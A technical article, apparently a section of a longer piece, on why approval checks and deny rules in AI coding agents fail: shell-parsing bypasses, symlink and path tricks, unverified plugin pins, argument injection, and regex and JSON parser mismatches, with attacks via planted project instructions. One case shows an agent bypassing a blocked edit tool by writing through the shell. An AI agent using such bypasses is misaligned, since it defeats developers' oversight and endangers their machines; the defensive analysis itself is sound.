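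OpenClaw also saved overly broad permissions for commands that used wrappers, which are programs that start other programs. GitHub's *OpenClaw's allow-always wrapper persistence could bypass future approvals and enable command execution* describes how the agent saved the permission for the wrapper instead of the program inside it. A developer who approved one harmless use of a wrapper could therefore approve later uses that ran a different program. The advisory lists version 2026.2.22 as the planned fix.

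Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has had similar flaws. In September, GitHub's *Claude Code rg vulnerability does not protect against approval prompt bypass* (2025) disclosed a parsing error that could let an untrusted command run without the usual confirmation. In December, GitHub's *Claude Code Command Validation Bypass Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) described errors in how the checker handled word separators and short options. The errors let commands bypass its read-only check and could let an attacker run arbitrary code.

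In February, GitHub's *Claude Code has a Path Restriction Bypass via ZSH Clobber* (2026) disclosed a flaw caused by a difference between shells. Claude Code validated commands as Bash, but some developers use Zsh, which has some syntax of its own for overwriting files. The checker misread that syntax, so a command could write outside the working folder without a permission request. Developers who did not use Zsh were unaffected. To exploit any of the three flaws reliably, an attacker had to get untrusted content into the text the model was reading.

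Severity scores are a poor way to rank these cases. The Cursor flaw scores 7.2 under version 4.0 of the scoring system, but CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22708* gives it 9.8 under version 3.1. The two scores also reflect different judgements of attack complexity, which is rated high in the 7.2 score and low in the 9.8.

Several fixes reached users well before the public explanation. Mistral released version 2.25.4 on 12 September 2026, a month before the advisory. For the OpenClaw expansion flaw, Corgea's *Duplicate Advisory* names 2026.5.18 as the fixing version. OpenClaw numbers its versions by date, so the fix probably came out about six weeks before the July notice. Cornelißen found a three-month gap for a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK for Python, a toolkit for building agents. The SDK could pass on a session's identifier in a form that the receiving program read as an option. Claude Code's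 automatic updates had also delivered all three of its fixes before the advisories appeared. Releasing the fix first protects people who install updates promptly, but a company that holds its tools at a fixed version has no public reason to update quickly until the advisory comes out.

Li counted 171 advisories about ways around shell approval between July 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 113 concerned OpenClaw and 58 concerned ten other agents. These counts depend on how closely people examine a product and how readily its developers publish small flaws, so they do not show that OpenClaw is the least safe. Li's replay of 33 attacks from published advisories is better evidence about current checkers. Under a policy that permitted only read-only commands, Roo Code's checker allowed 17 of the attacks, and Cline's and Qwen Code's each allowed 21. Roo Code's checker asked about only 4 of 161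 harmless read-only commands, so it caused little inconvenience.

### Approving only what the checker can read exactly

Developers can respond to each flaw by adding another forbidden form to the checker, but a form nobody has thought of will still get through. A more thorough repair is to have the checker parse each command into a structure, approve it only if it can fully interpret every part, and refer all other commands to a person.

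Joshi makes this an invariant, a condition that must always hold. In any mode that uses approval requests, a command may run without one only if the checker's strict reading "models every character exactly as every supported shell would". A command that doesn't look dangerous can still fail this test, because the checker requests approval whenever it cannot establish that *c(x)* and *e(x)* are equal.

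Such a checker examines each part of the parsed command. It might accept a program's name followed by plain words, or several such commands joined by an operator whose behaviour it models. A variable, an embedded command or an unfamiliar operator triggers a request for approval, because the result depends on something the checker has not worked out. The checker also needs information about what each accepted program does with its arguments.

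Joshi describes a small grammar of safe syntax as an alternative to a list of unsafe syntax. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, because syntax outside the grammar triggers a request for approval.

A strict reading is not enough for deny rules, because it may fail to parse an oddly written command and so miss a deletion inside it. That is acceptable if the checker then asks for approval, but a rule that forbids deletions has to catch the command. Joshi therefore proposes a second, permissive reading that catches anything that might match a deny rule. The March flaw in OpenClaw shows why a checker should not use such a broad reading to grant permission.

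Small exceptions also need care. Sending unwanted output to the system's null device, which discards it, is harmless, and a checker that asks about every redirection "trains people to click yes". Joshi would let a few such forms pass if the checker reads each one exactly. Even commands that only display the state of a Git repository can be unsafe, because the repository's own files can cause Git to run a program. Joshi therefore sets conditions on the surrounding folders as well as the command's text. For example, the command must not point Git to another folder or configuration, and must not create Git's own storage files first.

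The invariant came from a fault in Joshi's harness. Its developers had written a parser to find a command's name, but the harness later used it to approve commands, and it was not exact enough for that. A review found that the parser misread some whitespace after someone loosened the rules. Joshi now requires a table of near misses with every loosening. A program inserts unusual control characters and spaces between the parts of each approved form, and none of the resulting commands may change from "ask" to "allow".

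These tables contain hundreds of strings for each approved form, and another collection of more than a thousand strings covers differences between shells. Even so, the harness does not meet the invariant, according to Joshi's self-assessment. Joshi gives only the verdict for this item, and a single counterexample was enough to fail it, so the result does not show how often the harness misreads a command. Still, extensive testing can leave a gap, so vendors who say their checkers are exact should be able to support that claim with more than a list of passing tests.

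Li's design, ShellPlan, parses each command once, accepting only a restricted subset of Bash, and compiles it into a plan that lists the programs to start and their exact arguments. It then checks the arguments against a specification of what each program may do. If the plan passes, ShellPlan has the operating system start the programs directly, without a shell, so no second parser can interpret the original text differently.

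Li proved, for a formal model of such gates, that ShellPlan executes only the plan it authorised. Li also proved limits on which programs and files an approved plan can affect. This second proof assumes, among other things, that the specifications describe the programs correctly, which Li could test but not prove. Li's threat model excludes commands that read private files outside the project.

ShellPlan allowed none of 4,174 attack cases. In a separate test with ten models, attacks succeeded in 62 of 90 runs without a gate and in none with ShellPlan. Li designed both the gate and most of these tests, so an evaluation on outside material is more informative. That evaluation used 60 recorded agent sessions and 1,523 commands from a public collection. ShellPlan wrongly allowed none of 348 commands, apart from exceptions that Li had already modelled. Its results matched Bash's for all 343 commands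 that Li compared from one set of recorded sessions. The evaluation also exposed limits, including sequences in which one command changes the folder for the next, and two commands outside that set whose results differed from Bash's.

### The cost of asking

A strict checker sends more commands to a person for approval, and an agent may fail its task if it cannot find an acceptable alternative. The ten models Li tested completed 93 of 100 harmless tasks without a gate and 74 with ShellPlan. Most of the losses came from smaller models whose commands needed approval. With ShellPlan, the six frontier models completed 56 of their 60 tasks, including all 36 standard development tasks, while the four smaller models completed 18 of 40. The number of tasks lost to a restricted syntax therefore depends heavily on whether the model can express its work in that syntax.

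Tests like these do not measure how people respond to approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 reports, users had let actions through automatically, some because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request was uninformative, often because it showed a command but not its effect on files. For example, a short command that runs a script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

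A developer's approval is also weak evidence that the command was safe. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval may reflect "habit, fatigue, or a need to keep moving" rather than growing trust. If a developer approves a forbidden command without reading it, the result is still a miss, even though the checker was right to ask. Each request to approve a harmless command may make this more likely. A checker that interprets more syntax exactly can therefore be safer than one that asks about almost everything, even if neither would miss a forbidden command with an attentive reviewer.

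Developers can save permissions to reduce approval requests, but broader permissions save more effort and carry more risk. Joshi describes permissions for an exact command, for every command with the same opening words, and for a whole tool. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" choices silently widen what an agent can do. It also cites Anthropic's figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. That approach depends on the sandbox staying in place. Li found that in OpenAI's Codex CLI, a command matching an approval rule ran outside the read-only sandbox the developer had chosen. Li reported this and the other newly discovered flaws to the vendors on 22 November 2026, allowing 90 days for fixes before publishing full details.

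Automated review is another way to spare the developer repeated approval requests, but it can be hard to understand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner's analysis of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that current systems often leave users to choose between repeated requests and a review process they cannot inspect.

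Nobody can answer an agent's approval requests during an unattended run, and agents handle this differently. *Harness Engineering* reports that OpenCode rejects every request in unattended runs, but Li found that the version from November 2026 approved them. The two studies may have examined different versions or engines, but a developer who relied on the earlier description could be wrong about what the agent will do overnight.

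According to Mondoo, a security company, OpenClaw's documentation treats authenticated callers as trusted operators and command approvals as "operator guardrails". On that view, approvals help people who already have the right to run commands, and bypassing them is less serious than an intrusion by a stranger. In one flaw, nested wrappers hid the start of a new shell from the checker, which then skipped a required approval request. OpenClaw accepted that this was a real bypass but, in line with its position, rated it as medium severity. It fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.24.

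Some documented modes offer even less protection. Li notes that Continue allows shell commands by default when it runs unattended, and that Cline has no approval list in the mode where it carries out work. Cornelißen reports that Claude Code's documentation makes a similar exception for tool servers that a project's files can define. Claude Code asks before using these servers in an interactive session, but loads them without approval in a non-interactive run because it cannot ask.

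## Files, plugins and identifiers that resolve differently after approval

A checker can parse a command exactly as the shell does and still approve the wrong action, because most commands and tool calls refer to things by name. A file path names a file, a version identifier names one state of a program's code, and a session identifier names one conversation with an agent. Before a program can act on a name, it has to resolve it, or work out which object it refers to. The result depends on facts outside the name, such as the current folder, the links on the disk or the contents of someone else's server.

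When the system is in state *s*, the checker takes the name *n* to mean the object *c(n, s)*, and the enforcer acts on the object *e(n, s)*. If the check happens in state *s₁* and the action in state *s₂*, the approval covers *c(n, s₁)* but the action affects *e(n, s₂)*. These objects can differ because the two programs resolve names by different methods, even if nothing has changed, or because of the race described earlier, in which something changes between the time of check and the time of use.

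In the office that clears out dated records, a link called "to-clear" might point to a folder of duplicates from July. The checker follows the link, finds nothing dated before 1 June and approves the deletion. If a colleague points the link at the May folder before the deletion starts, the agent deletes records that the policy protects. Such accidents are more likely when the agent has to wait for a person to answer a prompt, because the delay between the check and the deletion can then last minutes or hours. A checker that judged the link only by its name could approve the same deletion even if the link had always pointed to the May folder.

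### Approval screens that name a different file

A symbolic link is a folder entry that points to another path, and a program that opens the link normally gets the file at that path. *GhostApproval*, published by the security company Wiz on 8 July 2026, reported that six AI coding assistants followed such links out of the developer's project. A malicious project could contain a link with an ordinary file name that led to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. If the developer asked the assistant to set up the project, the assistant could change that file, which in the worst case would let the attacker run code on the machine.

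| Assistant | What the developer saw | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | A prompt that named the link | Rejected the report as outside its threat model, though current versions show a warning |
| Cursor | A preview that named the link | Fixed in version 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
| Antigravity (Google) | A prompt that named the link | Fixed on 22 May |
| Amazon Q Developer (Amazon Web Services) | An undo button, after the write | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 (CVE-2026-12958) |
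| Windsurf (Cognition) | Accept and reject buttons, after the write | Acknowledged the report on 23 June, with no further update |
| Augment | No prompt | Acknowledged the report on 24 February, with no further update |

Only Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity showed the developer a misleading name before writing. Amazon Q and Windsurf changed the file first and then offered to reverse the change, so the check came after the use. Showing the correct path would fix the prompts in the first three assistants, but it would come too late in Amazon Q and Windsurf. Augment had no prompt and needed one. It also followed links when reading. When Wiz's researchers asked it about cloud credentials in the project, it displayed the contents of a test file from outside it.

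In several cases, the product already had the correct information. In Claude Code, the model's written reasoning identified the file as a link to a settings file, but the approval prompt showed only the file's harmless name. Amazon Q's model also identified the link and made the change anyway. A harness that copies the file name from the tool call into its approval prompt can mislead the developer even when the model has described the target correctly.

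Amazon, Google and Cursor released fixes between 83 and 98 days after Wiz reported the problem to them. Anthropic disputed that the problem was a flaw. It told Wiz that a developer must confirm trust in a folder before starting a session there, and that the developer in this scenario had also approved the edit. Wiz answered that consent requires accurate information, which the prompt did not give.

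Wiz has the better argument about the prompt. There would be no reason to ask before each edit if trusting the folder already approved every edit, and a developer who trusts a project hasn't agreed to changes outside it. But as Anthropic's argument suggests, a better prompt can't prevent all the harm from a malicious project that the developer has chosen to trust, because the project can also do harm in other ways, such as through its build scripts.

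Wiz has since found that Claude Code versions from 2.1.173 onwards resolve links and warn the developer before writing to sensitive files. On 7 July, Anthropic told Wiz that it had added the warning in version 2.1.32, released on 5 February, nine days before Wiz submitted its report. Wiz's summary lists Claude Code at version 2.1.42, which is later than 2.1.32, so it is unclear why the researchers did not see a warning.

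### Keeping a path inside a folder

Many agent tools apply a simpler rule that a file must be inside a permitted folder. To apply it correctly, a program must make the path absolute, resolve any links and references to parent folders, and compare the result with the permitted folder one folder name at a time. Some programs compare only the opening characters of the two paths, so they wrongly accept a neighbouring folder whose name starts the same way. Rules about web domains have a similar weakness if the checker compares the start of an address instead of the host the network software will contact.

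A program can also have a correct containment check but not use it everywhere. The part of OpenClaw that embeds audio in web chats did not check that a file was inside the permitted media folder, according to a record published in May by the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). An attacker who could influence the path in an agent's reply could make OpenClaw read audio-like files elsewhere on the computer and put their contents in the chat. Version 2026.4.15 fixed the flaw.

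According to rulestack's *Claude Code below 2.1.251* (2026), the sandbox in Claude Code isolates shell commands, but Claude Code's file tools run outside it. On macOS, before version 2.1.251, sandboxed code could influence where the edit tool wrote and make an edit land outside the workspace (CVE-2026-88968).

### Plugins pinned to a version that nobody verified

Coding agents can install plugins written by other people. A plugin can change after someone reviews it, so a plugin that was safe at review may be unsafe by the time a developer installs it. In an August guide to securing Claude Code plugins, Red Hat (2026) warned about updates that have neither a fixed version nor a content hash. A developer who reinstalls such a plugin gets whatever code is then on the project's default branch.

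A content hash is a short string computed from the content, so changing the content changes the string. Git, a widely used version-control system, labels each snapshot of a project with a 40-character hash. A marketplace can review one snapshot of a plugin and then pin the plugin to that snapshot's hash. Every later installation should then deliver the reviewed code.

That depends on whether the agent only uses the hash to request a snapshot or also checks that the snapshot it receives matches the hash. *Plugin4Shell*, which the security company AIR published on 17 September 2026, reported that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested the pinned snapshot but never verified what they received. Someone who controlled the repository storing a plugin's code could make the request resolve to different code. The agent would install that code and report that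 it had installed the pinned version.

AIR calls this a zero-click flaw because the attack works without any action by the developer. The substituted plugin runs with the developer's permissions. The attacker must control the repository behind a plugin, but this is realistic. AIR had earlier reported takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills, another kind of agent add-on, and those takeovers affected 134,000 agents.

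Months may pass between review and installation, but pinning should make that gap irrelevant because a hash always identifies the same content. The agents lost that benefit by skipping the comparison.

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix that identifies the snapshot on the disk and stops the installation unless it matches the pin. Anthropic added the fix in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI added it in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan to fix the Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

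A marketplace cannot make this repair for its users, because the agent resolves the pin on the developer's machine. AIR notes that a marketplace could restrict which hosting services it accepts, but this would exclude services that the agents officially support and would not protect the Gemini CLI. AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. The fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI are better evidence of a real flaw than AIR's description of its importance.

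### Session identifiers that do more than identify a session

Agents built with the Claude Agent SDK for Python run on Claude Code's command-line program. An application can resume an earlier conversation by giving the SDK that session's identifier, which the SDK passes to the program. Command-line programs receive both values and options as text and distinguish them by their form. Before version 0.2.121, the SDK did not check the identifier's form, so the program could treat a specially formed identifier as an option (CVE-2026-96620).

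Security NEXT's *「Claude Agent SDK」に引数注入の脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese trade-press report, covers an argument-injection vulnerability in the Claude Agent SDK. The SDK treated a piece of text as a session name, but the command-line program treated the same text as an instruction to load a new configuration. That configuration could define an MCP server, and the program would run the server's start-up command as soon as it launched. The report notes that an attacker could use this to bypass the SDK's permission controls.

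The advisory rated the flaw critical, but Cornelißen points out that it affected only applications that accepted a session identifier from an outsider, for instance through a web address or a form. Applications that created and stored their own identifiers were safe. The rating therefore describes the possible damage to an exposed application, and developers still have to check where their application gets its identifiers to know whether it was exposed. Anthropic released the fix on 17 July 2026.

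An identifier can also create a security flaw when the receiving program reads it correctly but treats it as proof of identity. CraftedSignal, a security news aggregator, describes such a flaw (CVE-2026-52869) in the MCP Python SDK, a toolkit for building tool servers and the programs that connect to them. In affected versions, anyone who obtained or guessed a session identifier could send messages to that session, because the server did not verify that each message came from the client entitled to use it. A repair has to tie each session to an authenticated client and check the client on every message.

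### A deny rule that guarded the wrong repository

*Claude Code deny rules* (Bell Main, 2026) describes an ambiguous name in the rule itself, whereas in the earlier cases it was in the request or in something the agent fetched. Bell Main was building a training course for software developers in two repositories, one for code and one for teaching material, and each had a folder called "content". A rule in the code repository's settings file denied edits to the content folder, and Bell Main meant the folder in that repository.

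The path in the rule began with a dot, which Bell Main took to mean the repository that held the settings file, but Claude Code's documentation defines such a path as relative to the current directory. The session started in the code repository, and once it moved to the teaching repository to do its work, the rule blocked edits to the teaching material and no longer protected the folder it was written for. The matching engine worked as documented, so no software update would have corrected the rule.

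The false blocks exposed the problem, since the missing protection in the code repository had produced no error. When Claude Code's edit tool was blocked from changing the teaching material, the agent made the changes through the shell, which the rule did not cover. Bell Main first assumed that a content-safety rule was blocking the edits because of the deliberately insecure examples in the course. The agent traced the problem to the path only after further blocks. A second rule, meant to stop the agent from reading a file of secrets in the code repository, had failed in the same way.

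Removing the dot might not fix the rule. The path would then start with a slash, which the documentation defines as relative to the session's primary working directory. That directory depends on where the session starts, and the problem arose in a session that started in one repository and worked in another. Bell Main therefore postponed the change until a test could confirm it. In the planned test, the agent attempts both an edit and a shell write to the protected folder from the top of the repository, a subfolder and the other repository, and must be refused every time. A test from the top of the repository alone would have passed even with the original rule, at least for the edit tool.

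### Deciding on the object instead of the name

Most of these flaws can be fixed by resolving the name first and then deciding whether to allow what it resolves to. For a file, the checker follows every link to get the canonical path, the single absolute path to the file's real location. Wiz recommends that assistants do this before they display a prompt. The enforcer then has to act on the same object that the checker examined. If the checker passes on only the original name, the enforcer will resolve it again and may reach a different object.

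Even a canonical path is a name, and another program can put a link in its place a moment later. When a program opens a file, the operating system gives it a handle that continues to refer to the same file even if someone changes the path. A tool can open the file once, check where it is, and write through the same handle without resolving the path again. This is practical when a program makes the decision in a fraction of a second. It is harder when a person may take an hour to answer, because the harness has to keep the handle open or restart safely without it.

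If the wait is long, the harness can store the resolved target with the approval and resolve the name again just before acting. If the two results differ, the approval no longer applies and the harness has to ask again. In the office example, this second check would catch the colleague's change to the link, but it would still leave a very short gap before the deletion, so a careful design also uses a handle. Saved permissions need the same treatment, since "always allow" for a path can outlast the file the developer had in mind.

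A handle fixes which file the program uses, but the contents of that file can still change. Where the contents matter, as with a plugin or script the agent is about to run, the harness can record a hash of them at approval and check it against the file before use. The check has to use the code on disk, since the agents in the Plugin4Shell case had the right hash but never compared it with the delivered code. A match shows only that the code is what someone reviewed, so anything harmful the reviewer missed will be in every installation.

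People approving a write also need to see its resolved target. Wiz recommends a warning when a write would leave the workspace, and argues that such a write should look very different from an ordinary edit. The prompt also has to appear before the change. Because developers often approve requests out of habit, a harness could also refuse writes outside the workspace unless the developer has permitted that location in advance. Showing resolved paths would also help people who write rules. If Claude Code had shown the full path that each deny rule currently protected, Bell Main could have seen the wrong repository's name as soon as the session moved.

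## Regular expressions and data formats read by two programs

The deny rule that guarded the wrong repository was a short text whose meaning depended on how a program interpreted it, and guardrails contain many such texts. Their rules often use patterns to recognise a command, a path or a banned phrase, and agents usually write the arguments of a tool call in JSON, a data format. The same pattern or JSON text can mean different things in different programming languages, which is easy to miss because it looks much the same in all of them.

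A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that describes a set of texts. Most characters in a regex stand for themselves, but some have special meanings. For example, `[1-5]` matches any one digit from 1 to 5, and `cat|dog` matches either word. A program called a regex engine reports whether a text matches the pattern and which part matched. According to *Is Reuse All You Need?* (2025), more than a third of Python and JavaScript projects contain regexes.

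### Patterns that match too much or too little

Suppose the office now writes its dates as year, month and day, and its checker must recognise dates before 1 June 2026. A developer writes the pattern `2026-0[1-5]`, which matches 2026-03-07 and every other date from January to May of that year. It doesn't match 2025-12-31, so the checker would let the agent delete last year's records, which the policy also protects. The pattern also matches the first part of the invoice number 2026-0412, because engines usually search for a pattern anywhere in the text. The checker would block a request to delete a July record that mentions this invoice. Every regex engine would produce both the miss and the false block.

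A few test cases would expose both errors, but developers often skip them. *Demystifying Regular Expression Bugs* (2021) cites earlier research in which developers had tested only 17% of regexes.

The coding agent Roo Code had a more serious fault of this kind, CVE-2026-110202. Before comparing a command with the approval list, its checker used a regex to remove redirections, which send a command's output somewhere other than the screen. As Cornelißen explains, the regex matched more than complete redirections, so it could remove an operator and leave behind the words it applied to. The checker treated what remained as a permitted command. Bash received the original line, interpreted the same words differently, and could run a command the developer had forbidden.

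The flaw has a severity score of 8.8. It affects developers who have turned on automatic command approval, and an attacker can exploit it by planting instructions in a project's files. No version fixes it. Roo Code (2026) announced in April that it would stop supporting its products on 15 May and archive the extension's repository. The last version, 3.54.0, came out that day, and the advisory followed in October. Users had downloaded the extension more than three million times, and it still installs and runs.

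Other reported flaws in Roo Code have also gone unfixed. VulnCheck's *Roo-Code 3.54.0 Auto-Approve Bypass via Shell Parser Word-Boundary Mismatch* classifies one as an "interpretation conflict", because the checker and Bash treated a comment as starting in different places. NVD's *CVE-2026-63108 Detail* describes another, in which the checker replaced parts of a command with placeholders before checking those parts for further commands. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81835* (2026) quotes the maintainers' reply to a separate set of reports, in which they confirmed that they no longer supported the project and did not encourage anyone to use it. The only remedy is to switch to another agent. The maintainers recommend Cline, although its checker allowed slightly more of the published attacks in Li's replay than Roo Code's did.

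As with file names, the enforcer has to act on what the checker examined. If Roo Code had passed the shortened command to Bash, both programs would have worked from the same text, but the command would have run without the redirections the agent had included.

### One pattern in two regex engines

A regular expression (regex) that works as intended in one engine can behave differently in another. Çakar, Lee and Davis (2026) explain in *Towards the Systematic Testing of Regular Expression Engines* that no single specification covers regexes. Each engine has its own dialect, and most dialects borrow from the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems and from PCRE, a library modelled on the Perl language.

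These two sources differ even on simple patterns. Suppose two programs use the pattern `1|10|11|12` to find the month in the text "10". An engine that follows PCRE tries the alternatives in order and stops at the first that matches, so it finds 1 (January). An engine that follows POSIX takes the longest match, so it finds 10 (October). Under the office's policy, only the first reading protects the record.

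The main measurement of how often engines disagree comes from *Why Aren’t Regular Expressions a Lingua Franca?* (Davis, Michael and colleagues, 2021), first presented in 2019. The researchers collected 537,806 different regexes from 193,524 software projects in eight languages: JavaScript, Java, PHP, Python, Ruby, Go, Perl and Rust. They used five programs to generate test inputs, with a median of 2,410 per regex, and ran each regex on its inputs in every language that accepted it.

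They found that 15.4% of the regexes behaved differently in at least two languages. For 8.1%, some input matched in one language but not in another, which would change the verdict of a simple filter. For 4.2%, the input matched in both languages, but the regex selected different parts of the text. For 7.5%, the regex selected the same text but divided it differently into groups, the bracketed parts of a pattern that a program can extract. A regex can appear in more than one of these figures. The last two differences matter when a checker uses a regex to extract a date or a path and then checks the extracted text.

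Some of the differences came from notation that has a special meaning in one language and none in another. JavaScript, for example, treats a common notation for the start and end of a text as ordinary letters, yet 31 JavaScript packages used it, probably by mistake. Other differences came from notation with more than one special meaning, such as the symbol that marks the start of the text in seven of the languages but the start of any line in Ruby. The languages' documentation omitted more than half of the surprising behaviours, so developers could discover those only by testing. Davis and colleagues also found bugs in the engines themselves, and the maintainers of the JavaScript, Python, Ruby and Rust engines confirmed some of them.

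The rates are out of date, since the study used versions such as Python 3.5 and Go 1.6. They also don't give the risk for a particular guardrail, because the 15.4% counts a difference between any two of eight languages. Some pairs differed much less often, and Java, Go and Rust agreed on most regexes. However, the generated inputs cannot have exposed every difference. No later study appears to have repeated the measurement with current engines, and Çakar and colleagues still relied on it in March 2026.

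The same regex can still behave differently in different languages. A regex can refer back to the text that an earlier group matched. If that group has not matched, JavaScript treats the reference as empty text and continues. In Python, Java, PCRE2 and .NET, the reference fails, as *On the computational complexity of JavaScript regex matching* (2026) notes. Proving that two engines agree is difficult because it requires a precise definition of each dialect. Among modern languages whose engines work by trying alternatives in turn, only JavaScript has a complete specification that proof software can process, according to *Formal Verification for JavaScript Regular Expressions* (2025).

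Differential testing is more practical, but engine developers and guardrail developers need to interpret its results differently. Çakar and colleagues warn that comparing engines produces false positives, because many disagreements reflect a known difference in dialect rather than a bug. They therefore propose testing each engine against itself. For example, repeating an already unlimited repetition should never change what a pattern matches. Such tests can help an engine's maintainers find faults. Of the 1,007 engine bugs the researchers analysed, 35% concerned the meaning of a pattern. But two engines can each pass these tests and still disagree. If a guardrail uses the same rule in both engines, its developers need to find those disagreements, including the ones that engine developers would treat as false positives.

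Many developers don't know that they should check whether a regex behaves differently in another programming language. In a survey of 158 professional developers by Davis and colleagues, 94% reused regexes, and 47% wrote them without regard to the programming language. *Regexes are Hard* (2023) found that some developers preferred regexes to other tools because they believed regexes worked the same way everywhere.

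### Three ambiguities in JSON

JSON represents data as text. A JSON object is a set of named fields, such as `{"action": "delete", "date": "2026-07-03"}`. JSON's grammar is small, and parsers rarely differ in how they read an ordinary object like this one. They can differ on less ordinary objects because the JSON standard defines which texts are valid but does not fully define what a program must do with them.

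The standard recommends but does not require that every name in an object be unique, so a tool call could contain two fields called "date". Many parsers keep the last value, some keep the first, and strict ones reject the object. Suppose the first date is 3 July and the second is 7 March. If the office's checker keeps the first and its database keeps the last, the checker approves the call and the database deletes protected records, even though both programs now interpret each date the same way.

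Some programs treat a missing field the same as a field whose value is `null`, and others do not. The office's deletion tool might reject a call with no date but treat a null date as "no date limit" and delete everything. If the checker's parser turns both calls into the same internal value, the checker cannot distinguish the call that fails harmlessly from the one that deletes everything.

Large integers cause a third kind of mismatch. JSON sets no limit on the size of a number, but many programs store every number in double-precision format, which represents every integer exactly only up to 2⁵³, or 9,007,199,254,740,992. Just above that, the format can represent only even integers, so JavaScript's standard parser normally rounds 9,007,199,254,740,993 down to 9,007,199,254,740,992, while Python's keeps the original integer.

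If these numbers identify records, a checker in JavaScript could examine one record and a database could delete an adjacent one. Identifiers this large are realistic because databases often use 64-bit integers, which can be about a thousand times larger than 2⁵³. Developers can avoid the rounding by sending long identifiers as text.

### Tool results in four agent frameworks

Tools also return data to the agent, and a guardrail may use those results as facts in its next decision. An MCP tool result can contain text, images and links to resources, a separate structured object, an error flag, and metadata. The software that connects the tool to the agent determines which parts to pass on and in what form. MCP's maintainers acknowledge that a tool's developer cannot know which form the model will receive.

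Patodiya (2026), in *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, tested this step in four Python integrations: OpenAI Agents, LangChain MCP Adapters, Google's Agent Development Kit and Microsoft Agent Framework. Patodiya followed each of 18 fixtures (tool results prepared in advance) to the object the application receives and to the message prepared for the model. In three integrations, Patodiya also captured the request that would go to the model's provider. At each point, a program checked whether the information a particular consumer needed was still there.

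The study found 13 unique divergences, cases in which one framework preserved the required information and another did not. Four concerned structured values, two concerned error flags, and seven concerned resources and other rich content. Only 14 fixtures could count towards this total, and the one that produced no divergence contained plain text. Google's framework met every requirement. OpenAI's passed three of the four structured-value tests in the object for the application but only one in the message for the model. Microsoft's turned structured values into text and passed none. Patodiya designed the fixtures to expose differences, so the count does not measure how often they occur in normal use.

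Whether a change matters depends on the program that reads the data. OpenAI's framework failed 21 checks on rich content, but in 18 of them it had only added null values for optional fields missing from the original. This would not affect a program that treats missing and null fields alike. If the checks also treat them alike, OpenAI's framework passes nearly all the rich-content checks, but the total stays at 13 because other frameworks still fail in the same cases.

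Patodiya also compared two ways of reading structured values. One reader looked only in the field reserved for them. The other, if it found no such field, tried to parse the accompanying text as JSON. Each reader examined the same 96 captured results, which came from six fixtures:

| Outcome | Reserved field only | Reserved field, then text |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct, including correctly absent | 49 | 74 |
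| Required value missing | 45 | 1 |
| Wrong value or type | 0 | 5 |
| Value returned where the source had none | 2 | 9 |
| Conflicting candidates | 0 | 3 |
| Text that the reader could not parse | 0 | 4 |

The more flexible reader recovered more values, but its errors were more dangerous. A fail-closed program has a reason to stop when a value is missing, but not when a value is wrong, because a wrong value looks the same as a correct one.

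In one fixture, the structured object contained the decision "deny" but the text contained "allow". With OpenAI's default settings, the reader that fell back on the text returned "allow". A documented setting changed the answer to "deny". An optional LangChain component exposed both values, which let the reader report a conflict. These results were artificial and no agent acted on them, but if the tool had been a guardrail's policy decision point, the default reading would have reversed its decision.

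Patodiya also had to correct the study's oracle. In a trial with 12 deliberate faults, it missed one in which the text of two resources was swapped, because it did not compare the exact text of resources. The repaired oracle caught all 12 faults in a new set. The repair raised the number of divergences from 11 to 13 without any new runs of the frameworks.

### When a generator and a validator read the same schema

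A developer can restrict which JSON is acceptable by writing a schema, usually in the JSON Schema language, that specifies the fields an object must have and the values they may take. A validator is a checker that reads the schema and a finished JSON text and reports whether the text complies.

Constrained decoding enforces the schema earlier, while a language model is producing text in small pieces called tokens. At each step, the decoder blocks any token that could not lead to compliant text. To do this, it first translates the schema into a grammar, so it needs its own interpretation of every rule. If that interpretation differs from the validator's, the validator may reject text that the decoder guaranteed was compliant.

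Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, distinguish two kinds of error. An over-constrained decoder blocks valid output, much like a false block, and an under-constrained decoder permits invalid output, much like a miss. The researchers ran four open-source decoders on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of tests. They counted the categories in which each decoder failed at least once:

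| Failure | Outlines | Llama.cpp | XGrammar | Guidance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Could not process the schema | 42 | 37 | 3 | 25 |
| Over-constrained | 16 | 18 | 5 | 7 |
| Under-constrained | 8 | 7 | 38 | 1 |

XGrammar accepted nearly every schema but permitted invalid output in 38 categories. The other decoders more often rejected schemas they could not handle, which is inconvenient but shows the developer that the guarantee doesn't apply.

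The same trade-off appeared when models generated output for real schemas. XGrammar accepted 69% of a set of large schemas from GitHub, but the output complied with only 28% of the set. OpenAI's commercial service accepted 9%, and its output complied with nearly all of those. These figures are an imperfect measure of how a decoder reads a schema, because timeouts lower them and a capable model raises them by writing valid output even when the decoder would have allowed invalid output.

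Those results date from January 2025, but a 2026 audit shows that the problem remains. In *DConstrain*, Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 305 schemas from the same benchmark, all of which their own decoder had rejected. Each schema required a value to satisfy either exactly one of several sub-schemas or all of them. XGrammar 0.2.8, in its strict mode, accepted 298 of the 305 schemas. For 124 of these, a search found a complete JSON text that XGrammar permitted and the original schema forbade.

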